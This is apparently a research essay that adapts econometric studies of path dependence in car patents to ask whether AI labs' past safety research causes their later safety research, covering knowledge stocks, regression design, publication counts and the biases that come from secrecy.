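# Does past safety research at AI labs cause future safety research? Estimating path dependence in research direction

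## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Path dependence in research direction is the tendency of past research to steer later research toward the same subjects. Economists have looked for it mostly in energy and transport. Car makers with more past patents in clean technology, for example, go on to file more clean patents. Labs that build artificial intelligence (AI) do both *safety work*, research meant to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, and *capability work*, research meant to make them able to do more. A lab with a long record of safety work may well keep adding to it, but it is harder to say whether the old work causes the new or whether both come from some lasting feature of the lab. The answer affects how much good a one-off grant for safety work can do after the money runs out.

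Imagine two labs that have each published ten safety papers every year on record. Lab A keeps publishing them because its earlier safety work makes new safety work easier. It already has the test suites, the labelled data and the people who know how to use them, so a new safety paper takes it less work than it would take a newcomer. Lab B's founders want safety work and set aside the same sum for it every year, whatever the lab did the year before. Someone who saw only the two publication lists could not tell which lab was which.

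Now suppose that a donor pays each lab for ten extra safety papers in a single year and then stops. Both labs publish twenty papers that year. The year after, Lab B returns to ten because its founders' budget hasn't changed. Lab A now has more tools and trained people than it would otherwise have had, which makes safety work a little easier, and it publishes perhaps eleven. The donor therefore got ten extra papers from Lab B, and got ten from Lab A plus a share of its work in later years. If funding were instead cut for one year, Lab B would go straight back to ten papers afterward, while Lab A would restart with fewer tools and trained people than it would otherwise have had.

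Both causes presumably operate in real labs. Founders who care about safety hire people to work on it, and those people build things that make the next project easier. The useful question is then how much of a lab's steady output of safety research comes from the founders' concern and how much from earlier work.

### Persistence and what might explain it

A lab's *research direction* is the proportion of its work that goes to safety versus capability, so a lab that doubles both has grown without changing direction. *Dual-use work* is hard to classify because it advances both. For example, a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is probably dual-use. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar category in the car industry, "grey" patents, which make petrol engines burn less fuel.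 These patents cut the emissions of each car but also make petrol cars more attractive to buy, so they could raise or lower total emissions. The net effect of dual-use work on safety is similarly uncertain.

*Persistence* is the observed pattern that past direction predicts later direction, whatever the cause. Labs A and B show it to exactly the same degree.

*Feedback* is the causal effect of past work on later work. It is present if the same lab would do less safety work now had it done less in the past, as is true of Lab A. Econometricians call this true state dependence. Heckman (1981) defined the term in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, a study of why women who have held a job are more likely to hold one later. A *lasting preference*, which is all that Lab B has, is a stable, unmeasured trait that produces safety work in every period. Econometricians call it unobserved heterogeneity.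 "Preference" has a loose meaning here, so a clause in the lab's charter or an office next door to a university with a strong safety group would also count, provided it is there whether or not the lab does the work.

Heckman recounts that the same ambiguity once divided economists over unemployment. Phelps argued in 1972 that a short-term policy that reduces unemployment also lowers it in the long term, because people who keep their jobs keep gaining experience. Cripps and Tarling assumed in 1974 that people differ in how prone they are to unemployment and that being unemployed does not make them more prone to it later, so a short-term policy would have no long-term effect. Both views fit the fact that people who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again.

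*Path dependence* is feedback in the direction of research, so that a past push alters the later division between safety and capability. If a lab's old safety work makes all of its research cheaper by the same proportion, there is feedback but no path dependence, because the lab's direction doesn't change. Usage varies on how long the effect must last. *Path dependence, innovation and the economics of climate change* (Aghion, Hepburn and colleagues, 2014) uses the term where early conditions matter for eventual outcomes, which seems to exclude an effect that dies away. A looser sense that includes temporary effects suits labs better, since a push that changes a lab's direction for five years is useful to a funder even if the effect is gone after twenty.

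Path dependence is called *lock-in* when feedback is so strong that a temporary push changes the direction of research permanently. Path dependence can occur without lock-in, so evidence for path dependence is not by itself evidence that early money has a permanent effect.

Labs also learn from one another. When one lab publishes a good test for deceptive behaviour, its rivals can use the test too. A *spillover* is the effect of other organisations' accumulated work on a lab's own output. Spillovers can create path dependence across a whole field even if no lab's past work directly affects its own later work.

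### The knowledge stock

To study feedback with numbers, one needs a measure of how much past work a lab has to build on. The usual choice starts from the *flow*, which is the research output of one year, and adds flows up into a *knowledge stock* in which older output counts for less each year:

K(t) = flow(t) + (1 − d) × K(t − 1)

Here K(t) is the stock at the end of year t, and d is the depreciation rate, the fraction of the old stock lost each year. Research depreciates because methods become outdated and people leave. Aghion and colleagues set d at 20 percent for car patents, a common assumption in work on innovation, and found that other plausible values gave similar results.

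At that rate, a lab that has published ten safety papers a year for a long time has a stock of 50. Each year it loses a fifth of 50, which is ten, and adds ten. The donor's grant to Lab B arrives in year 1:

| Year | Flow | Left over from the previous stock | Stock at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 1 (grant) | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 10 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 10 | 46.4 | 56.4 |

The ten extra papers make the stock 10 higher in year 1, 8 higher in year 2 and 6.4 higher in year 3. Lab B's flow has meanwhile returned to ten. A stock is only an accounting measure, so a larger one changes what a lab does only if there is feedback.

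Holding d constant is convenient but perhaps doubtful in machine learning. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed more than 5,000 scientists through the rise of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which took off after a striking result in image recognition in 2012. Scientists who stayed close to their earlier topics published more, but after the change their papers tended to have less impact. Bao, Lu and Li interpret this as old expertise losing value abruptly, whereas the formula assumes it loses the same fraction every year. If safety research goes through a similar change, a stock computed with d at 20 percent will overstate how much past work a lab can still build on.

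### From a table of labs to an estimate of feedback

An estimate requires a *panel*, a table covering the same labs over many years, with one row for each lab in each year. The car study's panel covers 3,412 patent holders over the twenty years from 1986 to 2005, so it has 68,240 rows. In a panel of AI labs, each row would hold that year's safety flow and the safety stock at the end of the year before. Data from a single year would not be enough, because labs with large stocks would have large flows whether the labs were all like Lab A or all like Lab B.

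A *regression* finds the formula that best predicts one column of such a table from the others. The formula gives each of those other columns a *regression coefficient*, which is the amount the prediction changes when that column goes up by one unit and the rest stay the same. If the coefficient on the safety stock is 0.1, the formula predicts one more paper this year for a lab with ten more papers in stock, but this doesn't show that the larger stock causes the extra paper.

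Labs differ so much in size that percentages are often more informative than numbers of papers. An *elasticity* is the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1 percent change in another, and the *stock elasticity* is the percentage change in this year's flow when last year's knowledge stock is 1 percent larger. In the example, the grant leaves Lab A with a stock of 60 instead of 50, which is 20 percent more. Suppose its stock elasticity is 0.3, close to the car study's estimate for clean patents. Then its flow is about 6 percent higher in year 2 than it would have been, or 10.6 papers, and falls to about 10.5 in year 3, so the effect is modest and fades. With an elasticity of zero, Lab A behaves like Lab B. An elasticity of 1 produces lock-in, in which Lab A publishes 12 papers in year 2, just enough to replace the fifth of its stock of 60 that it loses, and continues to publish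 12 a year indefinitely.

All this assumes that the elasticity measures feedback, but in a naive regression it does not. Suppose one lab averages twenty safety papers a year and another averages two, both because of lasting preferences alone. When their data are pooled, large stocks go with large flows, so the coefficient is large although neither lab has any feedback. The standard remedy is a *fixed effect*, a separate constant for each lab that absorbs whatever about it does not change over time. The regression then in effect tests whether a lab's next flow is above its own usual level when its stock is above its own usual level. Heckman shows that leaving out these constants pushes the estimated effect of past experience upward. Fixed effects do not absorb changes over time, however, so if a new head of research arrives in year five and cares more about safety than the last one did, the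 change will look like feedback.

Some changes affect every lab at once. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that research on understanding the inner workings of models fell from 55.9 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 percent in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and constraining models grew from 18 percent to 60 percent. The paper links the shift to the spread of chat models, which neither a lab's past work nor its founders' tastes would explain. Regressions account for such shared changes by adding a constant for each year.

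One more complication is that papers come in whole numbers, and for many labs in many years the number is zero. An ordinary regression can predict minus two papers, and one that works with logarithms breaks down at zero, which has none. A *count model* avoids both problems by predicting an expected number that is always positive. Reduced to essentials, the count model for lab i in year t is:

expected flow(i, t) = a(i) × b(t) × K(i, t − 1)^e

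The constant a(i) is the lab's fixed effect, b(t) is the constant for the year, and e is the stock elasticity. Aghion and colleagues estimate an equation of this form, with fuel prices, spillovers and the firm's stock of petrol-engine patents as further factors. A stock of zero is still a problem, because the formula then predicts that the lab will never publish anything. Aghion and colleagues mark firms with no stock using an extra variable, and young labs would need the same treatment.

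A single equation of this kind can show feedback in safety work, but showing path dependence requires a second equation for capability work, to check that the safety stock raises the safety flow by a larger percentage than it raises the capability flow. Aghion and colleagues include the corresponding condition for clean and dirty patents in their predictions.

### Where the question comes from

The question belongs to the economics of directed technical change, the study of what steers innovation toward one technology rather than another. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, trace the idea to Hicks, who suggested in 1932 that inventors look for ways to save labour when it becomes expensive. Acemoglu gave the theory its standard modern form around 2000, and in 2012 he and three co-authors applied it to clean and dirty energy. In their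 model, scientists work on the technology where an invention will earn the most. The more advanced technology has a larger market and offers a better base to build on. The scarcer kind of energy sells at a higher price, but the advantages of the leading technology outweigh this as long as clean and dirty energy can readily replace each other. Without intervention, research therefore continues to favour the leading technology. A large enough intervention in favour of the other technology can reverse this, and under some conditions a temporary one is enough.

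This reasoning may not carry over to AI safety, because a better petrol engine has a ready market and it is less clear what market a safety paper serves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) suggests one, using a theoretical model in which businesses that build on an AI model bear costs when it is unsafe and will therefore pay more for a safer one. That would give the AI model's developer a reason to invest in safety, but it does not by itself make this year's investment depend on last year's. A simpler mechanism seems to apply more readily to AI safety. Aghion, Hepburn and colleagues observe that scientists work in areas that are well funded and where other good scientists work, which is not specific to energy.

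The answer affects how funders should value grants for safety research. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 forum post based on a table of 323 events in the field's history, a single donor, Open Philanthropy, dominated the early funding. Its spending on technical safety rose from $6.56 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, mostly because of one $30 million grant to OpenAI. Governments have since begun funding safety research too; Amii (2026), a Canadian research institute, describes grants to two of its projects under a coalition led by the UK's AI Security Institute. Some grants are brief by design, such as the $200,000 that Founders Pledge gave the research group Apart for a six-month task force on AI manipulation. An *early funding push* is temporary money or staff for safety work, given while the safety stock is small. Giving early is appealing partly because ten extra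 papers enlarge a stock of 50 by 20 percent but a stock of 500 by only 2 percent, although this doesn't mean that early money produces more papers in the end. If labs resemble Lab A, a funder should count some later work among the results of such a push, but if they resemble Lab B, the funder should count only the work the grant pays for directly.

No published estimate of feedback in safety work at AI labs seems to exist. Searches of preprints and the web in late 2026 found none, though they did not separately cover NBER and SSRN, the two large collections of economics working papers. The nearest studies measure other things. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorts the companies' published safety papers into categories of research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) uses a regression on safety papers to explain which of them reach the top 1 percent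 by citations. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) uses the idea of lock-in to examine whether AI research as a whole has become less diverse, and Bao and colleagues follow individual scientists through a change of method that was not specific to safety. The closest thing to a measurement of the feedback's size still comes from car patents.

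## What the study of car patents measured and found

Aghion and colleagues wanted to know whether a carbon tax would lead car makers to invent cleaner cars, and they used fuel prices as a stand-in for the tax. Past research mattered to them because a large stock of engine patents might keep firms working on engines even after governments introduced a mild tax. Popp had found in 2002 that energy prices and past knowledge both steer energy research in the United States. But he used national totals, and a boom or recession can move a country's fuel prices and patents at the same time. Aghion and colleagues therefore followed individual patent holders, who sell in different countries and so face different fuel prices in the same year.

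### What went into the panel

The study counted a patent as clean if it concerns electric, hybrid or hydrogen vehicles and as dirty if it concerns the internal combustion engine, based on the technology codes that patent offices assign. For example, Yamaha's patent for an electric vehicle power supply, first filed in Japan in 1998, counts as clean, and a patent for a twelve-cylinder engine counts as dirty.

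Most patents are worth very little, so a count of all patents would mostly measure minor ideas. The study uses only *triadic* patents, which protect an invention in Europe, Japan and the United States. Few holders would pay for all three to protect something trivial. The data contain 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty triadic patents, compared with about 214,000 clean and 763,000 dirty applications of every kind.

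Clean research was a small field for most of the period. In the 1980s firms filed about one clean patent for every ten dirty ones, and by 2005 about six for every ten. The average holder in the panel filed 0.08 clean patents a year, so more than nine in ten of its yearly records contain no clean patent. Nearly three in ten holders are individuals, many of whom presumably patented only once or twice. The results held when Aghion and colleagues dropped the least inventive holders, who together account for 5 percent of the patents.

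### The equation for clean patents

The equation extends the count model for a single knowledge stock. With the minor controls gathered into one term, it is:

clean patents(i, t) = a(i) × b(t) × F^p × SC^q × SD^r × KC^e × KD^g × controls

The left side is the predicted number of clean patents for firm i in year t. As before, a(i) is the firm's fixed effect and b(t) is the constant for the year. The five capital-letter terms describe firm i in the previous year, which allows time for research to produce a patent. Their exponents are elasticities.

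F is the price of fuel, including tax, in the countries where the firm expects to sell. Sales figures by country don't exist for small firms, so Aghion and colleagues estimated each firm's markets from where it took out patents between 1965 and 1985, assuming that firms seek protection where they hope to find customers. If a firm had filed twenty patents in the United States and ten in Germany, American prices would get a weight of two-thirds and German prices one-third, before adjusting for the size of each economy. The regressions start in 1986, so nothing a firm did during the period studied could change its weights.

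SC and SD are the spillover terms, which measure the clean and dirty stocks of other firms. Here the weights depend on where the firm's own inventors worked between 1965 and 1985, because people learn from research done near them. For example, Toyota's scientists in American laboratories expose Toyota to American knowledge, wherever its headquarters are.

KC and KD are the firm's own clean and dirty stocks. The controls are income per person in the firm's markets and the markers for firms with no stock.

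A second equation predicts dirty patents from the same terms, with its own constants and exponents. The table lists the baseline elasticities from both equations. The last column is the first column of figures minus the second, which is approximately the change in the ratio of clean to dirty patents.

| 1 percent more | Clean patents | Dirty patents | Ratio of clean to dirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel price | +0.970 | −0.565 | +1.535 |
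| Other firms' clean stock | +0.268 | −0.093 | +0.361 |
| Other firms' dirty stock | −0.168 | +0.151 | −0.319 |
| Own clean stock | +0.306 | −0.002 | +0.308 |
| Own dirty stock | +0.139 | +0.557 | −0.418 |

### Why path dependence takes two equations

The 0.306 represents a change in the direction of research, not just an increase in all research, only because the corresponding figure for dirty patents is about zero.

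Firms with more engine patents go on to file more patents of both kinds, but their research shifts further toward engines. A 1 percent larger stock of dirty patents raises new clean patents by 0.139 percent and new dirty patents by 0.557 percent, four times as much. Someone who looked only at the clean equation might conclude that engine research leads to clean cars, because that equation leaves out the larger effect on dirty patents.

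Suppose a firm files ten clean and twenty dirty patents a year, so a third of its patents are clean. If its dirty stock were 10 percent larger, it would file about 10.1 clean and 21.1 dirty patents, and the clean share would fall to 32.5 percent. If its clean stock were 10 percent larger instead, it would file about 10.3 clean patents and still twenty dirty ones, and the clean share would rise to 34 percent. Both shifts are in the direction expected under path dependence, but each is less than one percentage point.

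Other firms' work adds a good deal to this. If every firm's clean stock grew by 1 percent, each firm's clean patents would rise by about 0.57 percent, with 0.306 coming from its own stock and 0.268 from other firms' stocks. The spillover estimates are less certain than those for a firm's own stock. For clean patents, the standard error, which measures how far an estimate might be off by chance, is 0.076 for the effect of other firms' clean stock and 0.026 for the effect of a firm's own. In the dirty equation the spillover effects are smaller, and when Aghion and colleagues added controls for subsidies and emission rules, they could barely distinguish these effects from zero.

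### Grey patents

In these estimates, the dirty category includes grey patents, which cover ways to make petrol engines burn less fuel. Aghion and colleagues also separated grey patents from purely dirty ones and estimated three equations. The figures below are again elasticities.

| Own stock | Clean patents | Grey patents | Purely dirty patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | +0.379 | −0.005 | +0.047 |
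| Grey | +0.185 | +0.418 | −0.141 |
| Purely dirty | −0.011 | +0.192 | +0.544 |

Each kind of research builds mainly on its own past. Firms with a larger grey stock also file somewhat more clean patents and fewer purely dirty ones, while a purely dirty stock has no visible connection with clean patents. The puzzling effect of dirty stock on clean patents in the simpler version (0.139) therefore probably comes from fuel-saving work, not from engine work in general.

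If dual-use work at AI labs behaved like this, a lab that had done a lot of it would find safety work a little easier, and the funder of a dual-use project could credit the project with some later safety papers. But I would not rely on this comparison, and I don't think a funder should either.

The 0.185 estimate has a standard error of 0.106, so it could easily be due to chance. The three own stocks and three spillover terms also tend to rise and fall together, so a regression can't easily separate their effects.

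Government research subsidies had no detectable effect on clean or purely dirty patents, but a 1 percent larger subsidy went with 0.08 percent more grey patents. Aghion and colleagues point out that most of this money was meant for energy efficiency, so the subsidies seem to have increased only the kind of research they paid for.

### The simulation

To see what their estimates imply over several decades, Aghion and colleagues ran their equations forward from 2005. For each firm, they predicted one year's clean and dirty patents, added them to the firm's depreciated patent stocks, updated the spillover terms and used the results to predict the next year. They then summed the stocks across firms and looked for the year when the world's clean stock would overtake its dirty stock. They describe the exercise as a rough exploration, not a forecast.

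With fuel prices held at their 2005 level, clean technology overtakes dirty technology only well after 2030. A 10 percent price rise narrows the gap but still leaves the date after 2030, while a 40 percent rise brings it forward to 2020. Rising incomes favour clean research in these estimates, so slower economic growth would delay the date slightly. If the 40 percent price rise cut annual growth by a quarter of a percentage point, clean technology would overtake dirty in 2022 instead of 2020.

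They then repeated the simulation with every stock frozen at its 2005 level, so that new patents no longer made later ones more likely. Both kinds of research grew much more slowly. At constant prices, the gap between clean and dirty was narrower than in the original simulation, because the dirty side no longer gained from its larger stock. But the 40 percent price rise did much less to close the gap, because the extra clean patents it produced no longer led to further ones. Path dependence thus favours whichever technology is ahead, but it also amplifies a push towards the other.

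Aghion and colleagues call the first of these effects "a kind of lock-in", but their usage is looser than the definition given earlier, since the clean stock does eventually catch up in their own baseline. They also suggest that governments could act strongly now and relax later, once the clean stock has grown. The simulation doesn't test this, because in every scenario the price rises once and stays up, so firms have a reason to do clean research in every later year. A three-year grant for safety work is more like a price that rises and then falls back, which none of the scenarios includes.

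### What moves the prices and what moves the stocks

The evidence on fuel prices is considerably stronger than the evidence on past research. Governments set fuel taxes, and those taxes explain much of why fuel prices changed differently across countries. When German taxes rise and firms that sell in Germany file more clean patents than firms that don't, the price is a plausible cause. Growing concern about the climate could have raised both the taxes and the research, but then we would expect higher electricity prices to go with more clean patents too. Instead they go with fewer, which makes sense if expensive electricity makes electric cars less attractive.

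A firm's clean stock, by contrast, is the result of its own earlier decisions. Fixed effects can't absorb a change of priorities partway through the period, and clean research grew quickly only in the second half. Suppose a car maker decided in 1995 to develop a hybrid and filed the same number of clean patents every year from then on. Before 1995, its clean stock and clean flow would both be below the firm's average for the whole period, and for most of the time afterward both would be above it. That pattern looks like feedback. The year constants don't solve this, because only some firms joined in the growth of clean research.

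The elasticity of clean patents with respect to the firm's own clean stock stays between 0.29 and 0.38 when Aghion and colleagues change the controls, the starting year or the measure of fuel prices. These checks offer limited reassurance, because they all compare firms whose stocks differ through their own choices. The regressions use each firm's whole stock, and a more convincing test would use only the part that earlier fuel prices had produced.

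There is also some doubt about why a larger stock would lead to more patents. The study's theoretical model, like Acemoglu's, relies on market size. A firm with better engines sells more cars, so each further improvement earns more, although the firm also gains less from improving engines that are already good. If the car makers' 0.306 comes mostly from sales rather than from tools and trained people, it is a poor guide to safety research, even if it is entirely causal.

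### Later evidence from patents of 2000 to 2016

Two web searches in late 2026 found no published replication of the 2016 regressions. The closest later study is Rozendaal and Vollebergh's *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies* (2025), which used the same definitions of clean and dirty for 3,646 patent holders between 2000 and 2016. It focused mainly on standards, the legal limits on new cars' fuel use or carbon dioxide emissions. It included knowledge stocks mostly to keep past research from distorting the results for standards.

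The stock coefficients are much larger than in the earlier study. A firm's own clean stock has a coefficient of 1.034 for clean patents and −0.077 for dirty ones, and its own dirty stock has a coefficient of 1.090 for dirty patents and −0.002 for clean ones. This is the pattern that path dependence requires, and it is sharper than before, since dirty experience no longer goes with more clean patents. The spillovers fit less well, because other firms' stocks affect clean patents roughly as before but have no detectable effect on dirty patents.

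There are good reasons to doubt that the coefficient of about 1 measures feedback alone. If it did, it would imply something close to lock-in for firms with large stocks. Rozendaal and Vollebergh did not estimate a separate constant, or fixed effect, for each firm. Their main regressions use a negative binomial model, which allows for very uneven patent counts, and use the firm's average yearly patenting before 2000 as a proxy for the fixed effect. Almost half of the patent holders (1,722) had no patents before 2000, and these all share a single indicator variable.

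The average also covers patents in every technology, so it measures how much a firm patents in general, not how much it prefers clean research to dirty. A firm that had always favoured electric cars would have a large stock of clean patents and many new ones every year, and little in the regression would control for that preference.

The earlier data also suggest that most of the gap between the two studies comes from the method and not from the later period. When Aghion and colleagues used patenting before 1986 in place of their usual fixed effect, the elasticities for own stocks rose from 0.306 to 0.883 for clean patents and from 0.557 to 1.067 for dirty ones. They suspected that this method leaves some lasting differences between firms in the estimate.

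A smaller part of it may come from Rozendaal and Vollebergh adding one to each stock before taking its logarithm, which makes their coefficient larger than the true elasticity when the stock is small. With a coefficient of 1.034, a 1 percent larger clean stock goes with about 0.5 percent more clean patents for a holder with a stock of one patent, and about 0.94 percent more for a holder with a stock of ten.

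The later study also gives weaker support for an effect of fuel prices. In the earlier study, a 10 percent higher fuel price, including tax, was associated with about 10 percent more clean patents. In the later study, a 10 percent higher fuel tax was associated with almost 3 percent more, and the price before tax had no clear effect. Rozendaal and Vollebergh report that their results for taxes and prices depend heavily on how they handle fixed effects, while the effect of standards holds up in nearly every version.

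Their counts also cover the years after the 2016 study's data ended. Firms began to file more clean than dirty patents in 2009 and were still doing so in 2016. The simulation had put the crossing well after 2030. These dates are not directly comparable, because the simulation concerned stocks, which respond more slowly than yearly flows, but research clearly turned toward clean cars faster than the simulation suggested. This doesn't refute the estimates of path dependence, because the simulation held fuel prices and the year constants at their 2005 values, and in reality they changed.

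Standards explain part of the change. Rozendaal and Vollebergh estimate that without them firms would have filed 2,041 fewer clean patents between 2001 and 2016, about an eighth of the total. They consider this a lower bound because they count only the patents that standards prompted directly, not later ones that followed because those patents had enlarged the stocks.

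## Measuring safety and capability stocks in AI labs

The car studies used patent records, which date inventions and sort them by technology. AI labs' research has no comparable record. Labs publish some of it at conferences, some as preprints or blog posts, and some not at all, and no office classifies which of it concerns safety. Anyone who wants to calculate a lab's safety stock has to start from counts that people made for other reasons, usually to measure the size of the field or identify neglected topics.

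### Safety papers at the main conferences

One count covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted from 2019 to 2026. It excludes NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model read each title and abstract and classed 2,328 papers as safety work. The last column of the table shows the stock calculated from the yearly numbers, assuming the usual 20 percent depreciation and no stock before 2019.

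| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Safety stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 9 |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 33 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 58 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 94 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 176 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 511 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,153 |
| 2026 | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 1,921 |

The trend doesn't seem to depend much on who does the counting. At the ten conferences *Whose Safety?* covers, safety's share rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. But both counts used a language model to apply a written definition of safety, and *Whose Safety?* calls that definition its main design decision.

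More than half of this stock in 2026 is new that year, compared with a fifth when output is steady, and papers from 2024 onward make up about 95 percent of it. The missing years before 2019 therefore hardly matter. But because the stock mostly reflects the last two or three years' flow, it would be hard to tell the effect of accumulated work from the effect of one busy year.

Persistence means that the labs that did more safety work than others in one year also did more in the next. Rapid growth across the whole field doesn't count, since a regression's year constants would remove it. A second search, through the full text of about 2,300 of the safety papers, found 107 with an author at Google DeepMind, 74 with one at OpenAI and 51 with one at Anthropic. These totals pool all the years, so they cannot show persistence, but the data behind them are public and someone could split them by year.

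Even then, two gaps would remain. The search for affiliations covered only safety papers, so measuring each lab's capability stock would require the same search through the other 53,466. The totals also depend heavily on what counts as a lab's own paper. Google DeepMind's researchers led only 42 of the 107 papers, so they joined or supervised most of them as projects led from elsewhere.

### Counts that follow individual labs

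*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) has the most relevant series for studying persistence, an estimate of the safety share of each lab's publications over time. It uses the titles of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 on Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index since 2023. A language model classified each work as safety or not based on its title. The estimated share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic.

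I think Anthropic's decline is only weak evidence that a strong early record in safety doesn't guarantee a high share later. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* suggests that Anthropic's product teams may have started to post more. The count also seems to have missed many posts that appear only on Anthropic's separate alignment site, which could explain part of the decline if most of them are recent. OpenAI averages about six posts a year, so a single post can move its share by about 17 percentage points. Google DeepMind's index includes a lot of applied science, such as work on biology or weather, which lowers its safety share without showing much about how it divides its work on language models.

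*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* uses a larger sample of 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, and classes 1,178 of them as safety and reliability work. The papers come from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Credit for each paper is divided by authorship, so if two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. Counted this way, safety and reliability make up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'. These shares are much higher than the conference figures because the sample covers only generative AI and the definition of safety is broader, including research on bias, for example.

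This dataset could supply both a safety stock and a capability stock, which makes it the best starting point for a panel. Most of its published comparisons pool the five years, so they show which institutions did more safety work overall but not whether the same ones did so year after year. Coverage also varies by lab. OpenAlex, the database behind most of the sample, has no papers from Anthropic, so that lab's record depends entirely on its website. Nobody collected papers from Meta's website.

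Weighting papers by importance is also difficult. The car study used patents filed in three regions to filter out trivial inventions. For AI papers, acceptance at a selective conference is a cruder filter than citations but a safer one, because one missing paper would distort a citation-weighted stock far more than a plain count. The dataset lacks the final version of OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions with human feedback, which has about 13,000 citations, while OpenAI's total without it is 17,709.

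An earlier count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is now mainly of historical interest. It found 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, an average of about ten a year per lab. It doesn't include capability papers, so it can't be used to measure how the labs divided their work between safety and capabilities. It also isn't an independent check on *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, which reused its data.

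### The equation for safety papers

The car study's equation for clean patents has a fairly direct counterpart for AI labs:

safety papers(i, t) = a(i) × b(t) × S^e × U^g × C^h × XS^q × XC^r × controls

As before, a(i) and b(t) are the constants for the lab and the year. S, U and C are the lab's own stocks of safety, dual-use and capability papers at the end of the previous year. XS and XC are other organisations' stocks of safety and capability papers. The exponent e measures the feedback from past safety work to new safety work. A test for path dependence would need two more equations of the same form, one for dual-use papers and one for capability papers.

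I would count papers by fractional authorship, as *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* does. This gives a lab some credit for joint projects but counts a supervisor's name on a student's paper for less than a project of the lab's own. I would also repeat the estimates with depreciation well above 20 percent, since machine learning methods become outdated quickly.

Dual-use work is the hardest to classify. The main example is training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This can make a model refuse harmful requests, but it also makes the model a better product. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* counts it as safety work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer to class doubtful cases as capability work because they want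 a definition that companies can't exploit to get around a limit. Each choice makes sense for its purpose, but the two could put the same paper in opposite stocks.

In the conference count, 457 of the 2,328 safety papers concern alignment training, the category closest to human feedback. Moving all of them to the dual-use stock would shrink the safety total by about a fifth. If they stayed in the safety stock, e would partly measure how past product development leads to more product development. A separate dual-use stock avoids this but adds one more number to estimate from very little data.

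Spillovers should be weighted by how much each lab learns from the others. The car study based its weights on where a firm's inventors worked, but location would be of little use here because several of the largest labs have their main offices around San Francisco. Co-authorship is more promising. If a fifth of a lab's joint papers were with one university, that university's stock would get a weight of a fifth. But a lab that turns toward safety will also find new co-authors who work on safety, so the weights should come from years before the period under study. A young lab has no such years. It is also possible that all labs learn mainly by reading papers online, in which case XS would be nearly the same for every lab in a given year and the year constant would absorb it.

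The fuel price term in the car study has no obvious equivalent for AI labs, which face no comparable price for unsafe models. Without such a term, anything that raises the demand for safety at one lab more than at others can look like feedback from past safety research.

The controls should include lab size, because some labs have grown enormously. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the computing power that five large developers use for research and development and for running models. These estimates would work as a measure of size.

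### Unpublished research and changes in publication policy

Labs keep much of their most valuable work private, especially methods that would help a competitor build a stronger model. They also have good reasons to keep some safety work private. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* points out that publishing the details of a safeguard can help people who want to get around it.

Secrecy probably makes labs look more focused on safety than they are. Suppose a lab produces enough research for ten safety papers and ninety capability papers, but publishes only eight of the safety papers and twelve of the capability papers. Safety would make up 40 percent of its publications but only 10 percent of its research. A lab that hid a larger share of its safety work than of its capability work would look less focused on safety than it is, but commercial incentives make this less likely.

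Secrecy affects the estimated feedback less if it stays constant. When a lab always publishes half of its safety work, its measured flow and stock are both half their true size. Their percentage changes are still correct, so the elasticity is unaffected, and the lab's fixed effect absorbs the difference in level.

A change in secrecy biases the estimate much more. Suppose a lab with no feedback produces ten safety papers a year and has a stock of 50, then starts publishing only half of its papers. Its measured flow drops to five immediately, while its measured stock falls gradually from 50 to 45, then 41, and eventually 25, so low measured flows tend to go with low measured stocks. A simple regression in logarithms on the five years before the change and the five years after gives a stock elasticity of about 2, although the true elasticity is zero.

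The estimate of feedback is thus biased upward, and the bias could be very large. It would be just as large if the lab became more open, since flow and stock would then both rise. The year constants would remove the bias if every lab changed its policy at the same time and by the same proportion, but this doesn't seem to have happened. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* reports some evidence that public output fell at all the labs between 2023 and 2024, and especially steeply at Google DeepMind. It mentions that the lab may have held back papers for competitive reasons, and also that it shifted toward its Gemini products. The shift to Gemini is a real change in what people worked on, and publication counts can't separate it from a decision to withhold papers.

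Predicting the safety share of a lab's published papers, instead of their number, partly corrects for changes in publication policy. The share stays the same if the lab publishes half as many papers of every kind, but it rises if the lab holds back only capability papers, which would look like a turn toward safety.

### Few labs, and labels that are wrong in the same way every year

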